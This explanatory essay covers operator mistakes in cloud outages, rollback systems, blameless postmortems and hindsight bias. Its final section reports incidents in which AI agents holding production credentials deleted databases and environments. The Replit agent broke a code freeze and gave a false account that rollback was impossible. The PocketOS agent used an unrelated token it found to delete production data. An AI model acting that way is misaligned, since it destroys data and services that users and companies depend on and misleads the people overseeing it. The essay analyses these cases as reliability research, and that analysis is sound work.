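Google's network tools have a similar weakness. According to Liu and colleagues, the programs that plan and regulate network changes may rely on the company's ordinary storage systems, which need a working network. A large enough outage, such as the one in June 2019, can therefore disable the tools for ending it. Google's break-glass tools do not depend on those storage systems. They are rarely used, but they share code with everyday tools, which helps expose their bugs before an emergency.

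Brown and Patterson had taken that idea further in 2003. Their recovery system replayed users' requests after a failure with the same code that normally processed them, so everyday use would expose many of the bugs.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson wanted to give operators something like the undo button in a word processor. They built it for an e-mail service, where an operator might, for example, set up a spam filter incorrectly and lose incoming mail for hours. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter but also lose all the mail that had arrived since. Their system works in three steps:

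1. Rewind: the operator returns the whole system, including its software, to a moment before the error.
2. Repair: the operator makes any change needed to fix the problem.
3. Replay: the system carries out users' requests again, this time with the repair in place.

A program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. The program stores what the user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, so a misconfigured server cannot corrupt the record.

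GitLab could go back to its 17:20 snapshot, but it couldn't replay what users had done since then because it had no separate record of their requests. With such a record, it might have recovered many of the lost comments and accounts.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the server wrongly rejected a message and told the sender, delivering it later could cause confusion, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection. Brown and Patterson's system therefore delayed the final rejection, typically by four hours, and immediately notified the sender that it would keep trying to deliver the message. This gave the operator time to fix the error so that the message could go through.

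In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replaying half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes more. Recording requests added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of them. This overhead was modest even in 2003, but the test had no human operators, so it could not show whether they would use the system well under pressure.

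### Undoing administrative commands automatically

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied a similar idea to AI agents that repair cloud systems. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and gives it a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. One agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher at the end than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, another agent reverses them, starting with the latest. The score may rise temporarily. In one example, moving work off a machine raises it from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty program version raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state, which scored 15.

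STRATUS fixed nine of 13 simulated cloud failures when it could undo a failed repair and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs often left the system harder to fix. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably do better on the first attempt, but the comparison is still good evidence that undoing a failed repair helps. The sample is small, however, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, finds that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

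Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a system with a higher severity score than it started with, assuming that every undo is perfect and nobody else is changing the system. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a command affects an application's own data or the outside world. Because the score measures health rather than data, deleting an unused backup might not change it. STRATUS handles deletions separately, by moving files to a backup disk instead of erasing them. It is also designed to refuse any command it cannot undo, though its rules may not recognise every destructive one.

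STRATUS builds its list of steps to reverse as it runs commands, so engineers can inspect the list only after the commands have run. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action before approving it.

Before undoing or repeating a command, an operator also needs to know whether it took effect. A server may carry out a command but lose its connection before confirming it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small AI models on tasks such as payments and database changes. When the models retried, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials. There were no duplicates on the three tasks where the server could recognise a repeated request by its identifier.

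Operators can also word a command so that it is safe to repeat. If an operator sends "remove 20 servers" twice because the first confirmation never arrived, the tool may remove 40. Sending "keep 980 servers running" twice has the same result as sending it once.

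## Is "human error" the cause of these outages?

Rate limits, approval prompts and backups all help protect services from operators' wrong commands. When such a command takes down a service, people often say "human error" caused the outage. This can mean that the operator's act contributed to the outage, which is usually true, or that it explains the outage, which is much more doubtful.

### The case for blaming the operator

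The ordinary view is that human error caused these outages, because without it they would not have happened that day. GitLab's database was overloaded but running until an engineer wiped it, and S3 was serving requests until an engineer entered a wrong input. Each act was a mistake by the engineer's own standards.

It seems natural to call the command the cause because it was what changed on the day of the outage. The other weaknesses had existed for longer without taking the service down. GitLab's backups had been broken for some time, and Amazon's removal tool already lacked a minimum capacity limit to protect the index.

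People who hold this view may also believe that the threat of punishment makes workers careful. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker quotes an editor at *Aviation Week and Space Technology* who argued this about the crash of ValuJet Flight 592, which killed 110 people. The plane crashed after taking off from Miami because oxygen generators in its hold caught fire. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had loaded the generators without safety caps. The editor approved of the charges, called the missing caps wilful negligence, and argued that workers need some fear of prosecution.

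### What the label leaves out

The ordinary test identifies too many causes. S3 would also have stayed up if the removal tool had enforced a minimum capacity, and Facebook would have stayed up if its audit tool had stopped the command. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that accidents in well-defended systems require several small failures, each necessary but none sufficient alone. If an outage requires both a wrong command and a tool that accepts it, removing either one prevents the outage, so the test shows that the operator's error is a cause but gives no reason to call it *the* cause.

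The command was new that day, which explains why S3 failed at 9:37 and not a week earlier, but this is less useful for preventing the next outage. Engineers remove servers routinely, and over enough removals somebody will enter a wrong value, which is harmless if the tool rejects it.

Dekker traces this way of thinking to a 1947 study in which Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones examined errors in Second World War aircraft. Pilots kept confusing the flap and landing gear handles, which were next to each other and looked and felt the same. Fitts and Jones treated the errors as evidence about the cockpit, which engineers could change, instead of attributing them to "pilot error".

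The ValuJet case also looks different in more detail. The work card told mechanics to cap any generator that had not been "expended", meaning used up. The generators they were removing were "expired", meaning past their approved life, but many had never fired, so they still needed caps. The contractor had no caps in Miami. Dekker asks how anyone can prosecute people for failing to install a part that nobody gave them.

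David Woods and other safety researchers call the simple account of an accident its "first story", in which human error is the cause and the remedy is to tell people to be more careful. In the "second story", the error results from weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation. Investigators often stop at the first story for practical reasons. Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows* (2014), by John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, quotes several from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: an explanation may be familiar, the evidence may run out, or other explanations may embarrass the organisation. It is also hard to trace causes back through a person, because a machine's log records what the person typed but not what they believed.

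Critics of the "human error" label sometimes go too far. Outages from management operations fell sharply after Google introduced CAPA's rate limits and capacity floors, which act on the last step before an accident. This is evidence against Cook's claim that such remedies do little to reduce the chance of another accident because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing. Cook's warning that they make systems more complicated is better supported, since safeguards at both Google and Facebook have had bugs of their own.

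Dekker also argues that counting human errors is meaningless because people use "error" to mean the cause of a failure, the failure itself, or any departure from a standard. A count can still be useful if the researcher uses one meaning consistently, but few published figures on operators' share of outages use the same meaning.

### "Should have checked"

Saying after an outage that the operator should have checked doesn't explain why checking seemed unnecessary. At GitLab, a glance at the prompt would have shown the engineer "db1" instead of "db2". But the engineer thought they were on the replica, which had already been emptied, so as far as they knew there was almost nothing to lose.

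Dekker makes the same complaint about more technical labels. "Complacency" means someone failed to take a situation seriously enough, and "loss of situation awareness" means they failed to notice something that later proved important. Both are judgments of the person, made by someone who already knows the outcome.

Knowing the outcome can distort those judgments. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original paper on the classic 1975 experiment. Students read a 150-word account of a historical or clinical event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred. Fischhoff assigned that outcome at random, so it was usually false.

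One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814:

| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

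Across all the accounts, estimates rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those told of a British victory gave much more weight to the British officers having learned caution than those told of a Gurkha victory did. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

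Later results are mixed. FORRT's replication record *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a success from 2021, with 890 participants, and failures from 2024 and 2025. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) reports that people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, but their memories of their expectations shifted towards what happened. The effect is real in some settings, but an investigator cannot assume that its direction and strength are always the same.

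Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, is more directly relevant to blame. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions out of ten. The case descriptions were identical except for a last sentence about how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, which is close to the range that counted as insufficient.

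Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested the same idea on investigations. They showed 212 people three invented hospital incidents along with an investigator's findings, and varied only the harm to the patient:

| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen | 42 | 45 | 67 |
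| Experts choosing at least one, out of 41 | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The change in responsibility ratings was small, about a quarter of a point. Participants also rated the incidents as highly avoidable whatever the outcome, so the bias affected whom they held responsible more than whether they thought staff could have prevented the harm. Patient safety experts blamed staff less overall, but they were also more punitive when the patient died.

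### How a blameless postmortem works

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow. In a blameless one, the participants can describe their own part without fear of punishment. Allspaw described the practice in a 2012 post for Etsy, which he later republished as Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, and Google adopted a similar approach in its book on reliability engineering. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which incidents need a postmortem, such as any loss of data or any outage that monitoring failed to detect. The work then goes roughly like this:

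1. **Build the timeline.** Each engineer recounts what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they assumed, and how they understood the order of events.
2. **Reconstruct what people knew.** Allspaw suggests asking for the story before showing anyone the logs, repeating it back to them, and then picking out the moments when events could have gone differently. At each one the facilitator asks what the person was looking at, what they were trying to achieve, and whether they were short of time.
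3. **List the contributing conditions.** These include weak tools, missing checks and unclear instructions, as well as the commands people gave.
4. **Agree on actions.** Each needs an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify.
5. **Review and share it.** At Google, senior engineers check the draft before the rest of the company reads it.

Etsy (2016) recounts a meeting in which an engineer who had caused a nine-minute outage told colleagues, "I just wasn't paying attention, I guess." The group was ready to record an engineer error, but the facilitator asked the engineer to go through the release again. Two colleagues had reviewed the code, and the engineer had waited for the automated tests and looked at the results page, but had read eight failed tests as zero. The page used a small italic font with slashed zeros, and most people in the room misread it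 too. The engineer had checked, so an instruction to check more carefully would not have addressed the problem.

Google's later workbook has a chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, that shows what steps 3 and 4 should produce. The example is evidently the accidental erasure of Google's content delivery network. An engineer retried a failed job to retire one rack. The program looked up the rack's active machines and got an empty list, because the first attempt had already erased them. A bug made the next step treat the empty list as "no filter", so it selected every such machine in the world.

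Google compares its postmortem with a deliberately poor version of it. In the poor version, one engineer is solely responsible and the proposed fix is to "make humans less error-prone". The fixes in the real one include an alert when more than a set share of machines goes out of service, and a rule that no single operation may affect several classes of server. Engineers can test whether these safeguards exist, which they can't do for a goal like making humans less error-prone.

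### GitLab's "5 Whys"

GitLab analysed its 2017 outage with the "5 Whys", a method from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why a problem occurred, then asks why about the answer, and continues until a deeper cause appears. GitLab's chain starts at the wiped directory and ends at a troll's report. Another chain starts from the same fact and leads somewhere else:

| | GitLab's chain | Another chain from the same outage |
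|---|---|---|
| Why was GitLab.com down? | An engineer wiped the primary instead of the replica | An engineer wiped the primary instead of the replica |
| Why did that happen? | Replication had stopped, and rebuilding the replica meant emptying its directory by hand | The engineer believed they were on the replica |
| Why? | The primary had discarded log entries the replica still needed | The prompts for the two machines differed by one digit |
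| Why did nothing prevent it? | Load had risen, because of spam and a job deleting an employee's account | The deletion command did not check which machine it was on |
| Why? | A troll had reported the employee, and the review system made the details easy to overlook | GitLab had not automated the rebuilding of a replica |
| Likely fix | Better handling of abuse reports | A script that refuses to run on a primary |

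GitLab's second answer explains why someone was deleting a database directory, but not why they deleted the wrong one. Its later questions don't return to that mix-up, which was central to the outage. GitLab planned clearer prompts, but neither of its lists of questions leads to that fix. The fourth answer gives two reasons for the load, but GitLab follows up only the one involving the troll, even though spam alone might have broken replication.

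*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) makes this criticism using the example of a hospital nurse who gives medicine to the wrong patient. One reasonable chain of whys ends at a badly designed wristband printer and another at a culture of "just get the job done". A full diagram has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a method that picks one or two addresses less than 3%. Card also disputes that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. Making it impossible to give medicine without scanning the wristband would stop the error whatever was wrong with the printer. Similarly, the script in the table would stop GitLab's error whatever had caused the load.

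GitLab's other list, on why recovery was slow, is better because its eight questions cover several causes instead of just one: the slow staging disks, the emptied replica, the rejected emails and the lack of anyone responsible for testing backups.

Allspaw would drop the method and ask "how" instead, because asking "why" tends to lead to asking "who". The engineer can answer "how did you decide which machine to use?" with facts, although changing one word will not by itself stop an investigator from following a single path.

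### Names and wording

The engineer who wiped GitLab's database put their full name in the internal incident notes, which GitLab later made public. Sijbrandij, the chief executive, recommended removing the name. According to Increment, the engineer argued that keeping it was the most transparent choice but eventually agreed to remove it, and still worked at GitLab when Increment's interview appeared. GitLab said it would redact names in future because other engineers might not be comfortable with the publicity. That rule is sensible even when engineers volunteer their names, since one engineer's openness can put pressure on others to do the same.

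Amazon and Facebook named nobody, but their accounts differ in how much they reveal:

| | Amazon S3 | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | "an authorized S3 team member using an established playbook" | No one identified, only "a command was issued" |
| What was wrong with the command | One incorrect input | Unexplained |
| What let it through | A tool that removed too much capacity too quickly | A bug in the audit tool |
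| Changes announced | Slower removal, a capacity floor, smaller cells | Stronger testing, drills and resilience |

Neither AWS nor Facebook used the phrase "human error". AWS mentioned a person but made clear that they had permission and were following instructions, then described the fault in the tool. Facebook called the outage "an error of our own making", which accepts responsibility as a company without explaining what anyone did. Both accounts protect the engineer, but only AWS's gives other companies a safeguard to copy. GitLab went further in its own account and reported what an engineer believed at each step, without blaming them.

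### Negligence, managers and ritual

One objection to blameless reviews is that they can hide negligence. Google's rule is to assume that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had", which will sometimes be false. Allspaw answers with the idea of a just culture, which tries to balance safety with accountability. Allspaw argues that engineers are not "off the hook", because they have to give a full account and help prevent a repeat. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* adds that teams must still talk openly about mistakes, because they cannot reduce the effects of mistakes they refuse to mention.

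This approach deals well with honest slips, but less well with someone who repeatedly ignores a rule they understand. Allspaw relies on front-line staff to say where acceptable behaviour ends, but gives no test. Given the evidence on outcome bias, one reasonable test is to ask how managers would have treated the same act if it had done no harm. For example, a company that let engineers delete production files by hand every week would have little basis for calling the practice negligent after it caused an outage.

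Critics can also argue that blamelessness protects managers from blame. If nobody owned GitLab's backups, somebody had failed to appoint an owner, and the phrase "no ownership" does not identify that person. But blaming the operator protects managers even more, because the inquiry ends before it reaches them. Dekker warns against simply moving the blame up a level, since a supervisor's decision also needs explaining. GitLab's chief executive, Sijbrandij, apologised personally, which placed responsibility at the top without blaming anyone below him.

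Postmortems can also become a formality. Google lists warning signs: engineers feel relieved not to be involved, teams are too busy to write properly, proposed fixes stay unfinished, and similar incidents recur. It warns that rewarding people for writing postmortems but not for completing the fixes makes the problem worse. Twice a year, it holds a week in which engineers compete to close as many outstanding tasks as possible.

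Some practitioners prefer to call their reviews "blame-aware". PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* explains that people easily agree with blamelessness but find it hard to practise, because a sudden failure provokes reactions that get in the way of understanding it. Admitting this is more realistic than declaring a meeting free of blame, but it may not be enough. Lea and colleagues say it is a common fallacy that people can overcome a bias just by knowing about it. Questions written in advance and a facilitator who was not involved in the outage are probably more dependable than good intentions.

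### Do blameless reviews prevent outages?

Allspaw and Dekker both argue that punishment makes people hide information. Allspaw says engineers who expect punishment stop giving details, so managers know less about how the work is done, and hidden faults remain until they cause another failure. This is plausible, and GitLab's outage fits it, since the engineer reported the mistake minutes before the alarms went off. Google gives a similar example, in which an engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer reversed it at once, described the incident at a company-wide meeting in 2014, and received two bonuses from colleagues. But these are single cases, and neither Allspaw nor Dekker gives figures for how much reporting changes when punishment stops.

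Google says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but again gives no numbers. Its best example is a second incident, three years after the disk erasure, that took a number of the same kind of machines out of service. Google says the fixes from the original postmortem "dramatically reduced" how far and how fast the damage spread. This is evidence for completing the fixes, but a company that punished the engineer and built the same safeguards might have done just as well, if it had managed to learn what happened.

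The larger body of research in medicine is discouraging. Card found little evidence that root-cause analysis, as hospitals practise it, improves outcomes. Card's list of problems, which draws on Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), *The problem with root cause analysis*, includes investigations that serve other agendas, look at incidents in isolation and lead to badly designed remedies. Lea and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of recommendations after serious incidents are "weak" ones, such as reminders, rewritten policies and retraining. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (2025), a review of work on mental-health services, found that root-cause analysis dominated the literature even though it rarely identified a root cause. Hospitals differ from cloud companies, which can often add a check to a tool within weeks, but the medical research shows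 that an investigation does not guarantee a useful fix.

A fair test would compare similar teams with and without blameless reviews over several years. Researchers would need a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report incidents, such as downtime recorded by outside monitors, because a team that stops punishing people may report more incidents while becoming safer. They would also need to track repeated failures separately, since these may not get a new postmortem.

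## What has happened when AI agents held production credentials?

Since July 2025, several AI agents (language-model systems that choose and run commands) have deleted production databases or taken services offline. They held production credentials (keys, tokens or roles that allow changes to the live system). The infrastructure carried out their commands as it would a person's.

An agent adds a step between the wish and the command, because a person makes a request and the agent turns it into commands. Either can go wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to empty a test database:

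- The engineer asks for the production database by mistake, and the agent empties it. The agent has obeyed a bad instruction.
- The engineer asks for the test database, but the agent empties production. The agent has kept to its task and hit the wrong target.
- The engineer asks only why the test database is slow, and the agent deletes a database. The agent has overreached.

In each case, the server receives the same deletion command with valid credentials. Readers can tell the cases apart only from a record of the request, which few companies publish.

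| Incident | What the person asked | What the agent did | What its credentials allowed | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes during a freeze | Deleted a live database | Changes to one database that held both test and live data | The user, with the deletion confirmed by Replit |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unpublished | Deleted and recreated an environment, by a newspaper's account | More than Amazon had intended | Four unnamed people, with the cause disputed by Amazon |
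| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Delete duplicate resources | Destroyed the live system | Deletion of the whole system | The user |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | Deleted the production database | Any operation in the company's hosting account | The founder and the hosting company |
| A personal website, July 2026 | Fix the database's structure and content | Reset all 22 tables | Direct changes to the live database | The user, on Reddit |

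### Agents that overreached

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an AI agent builds it. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. By SaaStr's account, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, and deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

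The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. SaaStr says that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin had also not realised that the app used a single database for development and live data, which meant that an agent doing development work could change the live data too.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). The deletion therefore has two sources, but the count of eleven warnings comes only from SaaStr.

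Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that nobody could roll back the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. SaaStr says the agent "lied", but it may have lacked the information. According to TechTarget, Masad said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

Many retellings also say that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. That explanation comes from the apology the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it. A language model can generate a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason led to the action, so the commands in the log are better evidence than the apology.

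The agent at PocketOS strayed further from its task and used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment. Crane did not publish the exact request. The events then ran as follows:

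1. The agent found that two credentials did not match, and chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

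The key was almost certainly a Railway token, not the AWS key that Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token, and both published the request, which went to Railway's own address.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this incident covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane was still partly right, because Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token that allows only one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

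By Abdelwahab's account, Railway's systems executed the command faithfully. The request was valid, and the API (the interface through which programs send commands) "honored it" as it would a request from a person's command line. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

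The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, because Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume. Railway later wrote that it had recovered the database and PocketOS had all its data back, though no one else has reported the full recovery. Railway may have used the separate disaster backups it keeps offsite.

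When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is right, the error partly resembles GitLab's, where an engineer on the primary database believed they were on the replica. But GitLab's engineer meant to empty a database directory, while nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete anything. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

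### The right task on the wrong target

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, engineer Alexey Grigorev recounts the loss of DataTalks.Club's course platform, for which he blames himself. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has built.

On 26 February 2026 Grigorev wanted to add a second website. The agent advised keeping it separate from the course platform. Grigorev told the agent to put both in one setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and the agent did so.

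The state file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice.

The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", since removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This command deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought the plan was logical and let the agent run it. The state file now listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots were deleted too.

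AWS support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Nolan (2026) interviewed Grigorev for the Fortune article *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, but the sequence of events still comes from Grigorev's own account.

In this case, the agent followed a risky instruction it had advised against, then mistakenly chose a command that affected more than the job required. Grigorev saw the proposed command and could have stopped it. Reading it more carefully might not have helped, because "terraform destroy" did not show which system the state file described. Google's script for retired switches had failed similarly when the data it read changed and the same command matched switches in use.

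In a July 2026 case, an agent confused a website's production database with a disposable copy. A developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems in its structure and content. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

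The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties before each use. The agent entered the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. This reset all 22 tables, and two disappeared because the old files did not mention them. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

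The developer had authorised the agent to repair this database, so the agent was acting within its assigned task. One wrong value turned a comparison into a deletion because Prisma erases any database it is told to use as scratch space. One wrong input at Amazon similarly turned a small removal into a large one.

### The dispute over Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon built and also sells to customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an AWS outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a full summary of the report. Amazon disputed the report on its corporate website and through spokespeople.

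| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system used by customers | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions |
| How long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not described |
| Why it could | It had the engineer's permissions and needed no second approval | A misconfigured role gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected" |
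| Cause | Engineers let the agent make changes | "User error", not AI |
| A further incident | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | Not at AWS |

Both sides accept that the interruption happened in December, that it involved an AI tool, and that the permissions in use were broad enough to allow it. Amazon called the tool's involvement "a coincidence". It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the further incident took place elsewhere in Amazon.

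Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, says in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro used CloudFormation, Amazon's template tool, to tear down and replace the environment, and that Cost Explorer failed for all of AWS's mainland China operation. He names no source. But an AWS spokesperson told Reuters that only one of the two regions there was affected.

Neither side has published what the engineer asked Kiro to do, so nobody outside Amazon can say whether Kiro followed its instructions or exceeded them. Quinn takes Amazon's defence to mean that the AI did exactly what it was told, but Amazon did not say so. Amazon did say that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, so either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned off the requests. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without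 intervention", which suggests that the requests were off.

Amazon mainly argues that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true of the permissions, because a role that allows deleting an environment allows it whether the command comes from a person, a script or an agent. If Quinn is right about CloudFormation, the deletion was not unusual either, because CloudFormation replaces some components when an engineer changes their settings.

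Amazon's argument addresses only how often roles are too broad, but the risk of such an accident also depends on how often the person or program using such a role issues a destructive command. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written it to, and a colleague can read the script first. By the newspaper's account, Kiro itself selected the deletion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers with this role would delete the environment in one of every 1,000 such tasks, and an agent in one of every 100. The same misconfigured role would then be ten times as dangerous when an agent used it.

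Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It published no figures, so the claim that the tool made no difference remains untested.

A second reviewer can catch a person's error as well as an agent's, so Amazon could consistently blame the user and then introduce peer review, though The Decoder found this awkward. It is harder for Amazon to explain the Financial Times's report that changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers using AI tools did not need it. If the report is right, working through an agent removed an existing check, which would not have happened with "any developer tool". Amazon has neither confirmed nor specifically denied this.

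### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's shopping website and app had several outages within a week. In March 2026, after further press reports, Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It said that AI-written code played no part in any of the outages and that AWS was not involved.

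AI's role in the other outages is disputed. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw an internal document that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and CNBC reported that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss it. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon's statement is the only source for the wiki's role.

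Here the engineer, not the AI tool, was the operator. Restricting the tool's credentials would have changed nothing, because the engineer's own were enough.

### How large were these incidents?

| Incident | Who lost service or data | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide | About 6 hours |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Customers and dependent services in one large region | 4 hours 17 minutes |
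| GitLab, 2017 | Users of GitLab.com | About 18 hours |
| Kiro | Users of one AWS service in mainland China | 13 hours, by the newspaper's account |
| DataTalks.Club | Students on one course platform | About 24 hours |
| PocketOS | One company and the rental businesses it serves | More than 30 hours without recent data |
| Replit | One company building an app | Unreported |
| Personal website | One developer and the site's users | Unreported |

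The three agent incidents with a reported duration all lasted longer than the Facebook and S3 outages, but each affected only one company or service, most likely because of where the agents were working. An agent with a token for one startup's hosting account can destroy that startup's data, while Facebook's command went to a network that every Facebook service shared.

There is also no sign that an agent caused the large outages of November 2026. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported ordinary technical explanations for them.

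Companies that run large systems may also be giving their agents safer work. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team operating Kiro's own servers. In one case, at 2:45 a.m., it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to an engineer. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu writes that the rest can be held for approval.

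In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein expects worse incidents as agents start to make repairs too. Hochstein is responding to a proposal that agents should answer alarms first and call a person only when they are stuck. Operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy, so an agent on call is a form of automatic control, and Hochstein considers agents the most complex software ever built. Hochstein's warning is a forecast, but far simpler automation with authority over many locations contributed to the long Google outage of June 2019.

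### Why the counts give no rate

The rate of harmful incidents is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks agents have carried out with production credentials. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be about one case per 5,300 tasks if agents had carried out a million tasks, or one per 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, so its list is best used as a set of cases to investigate.

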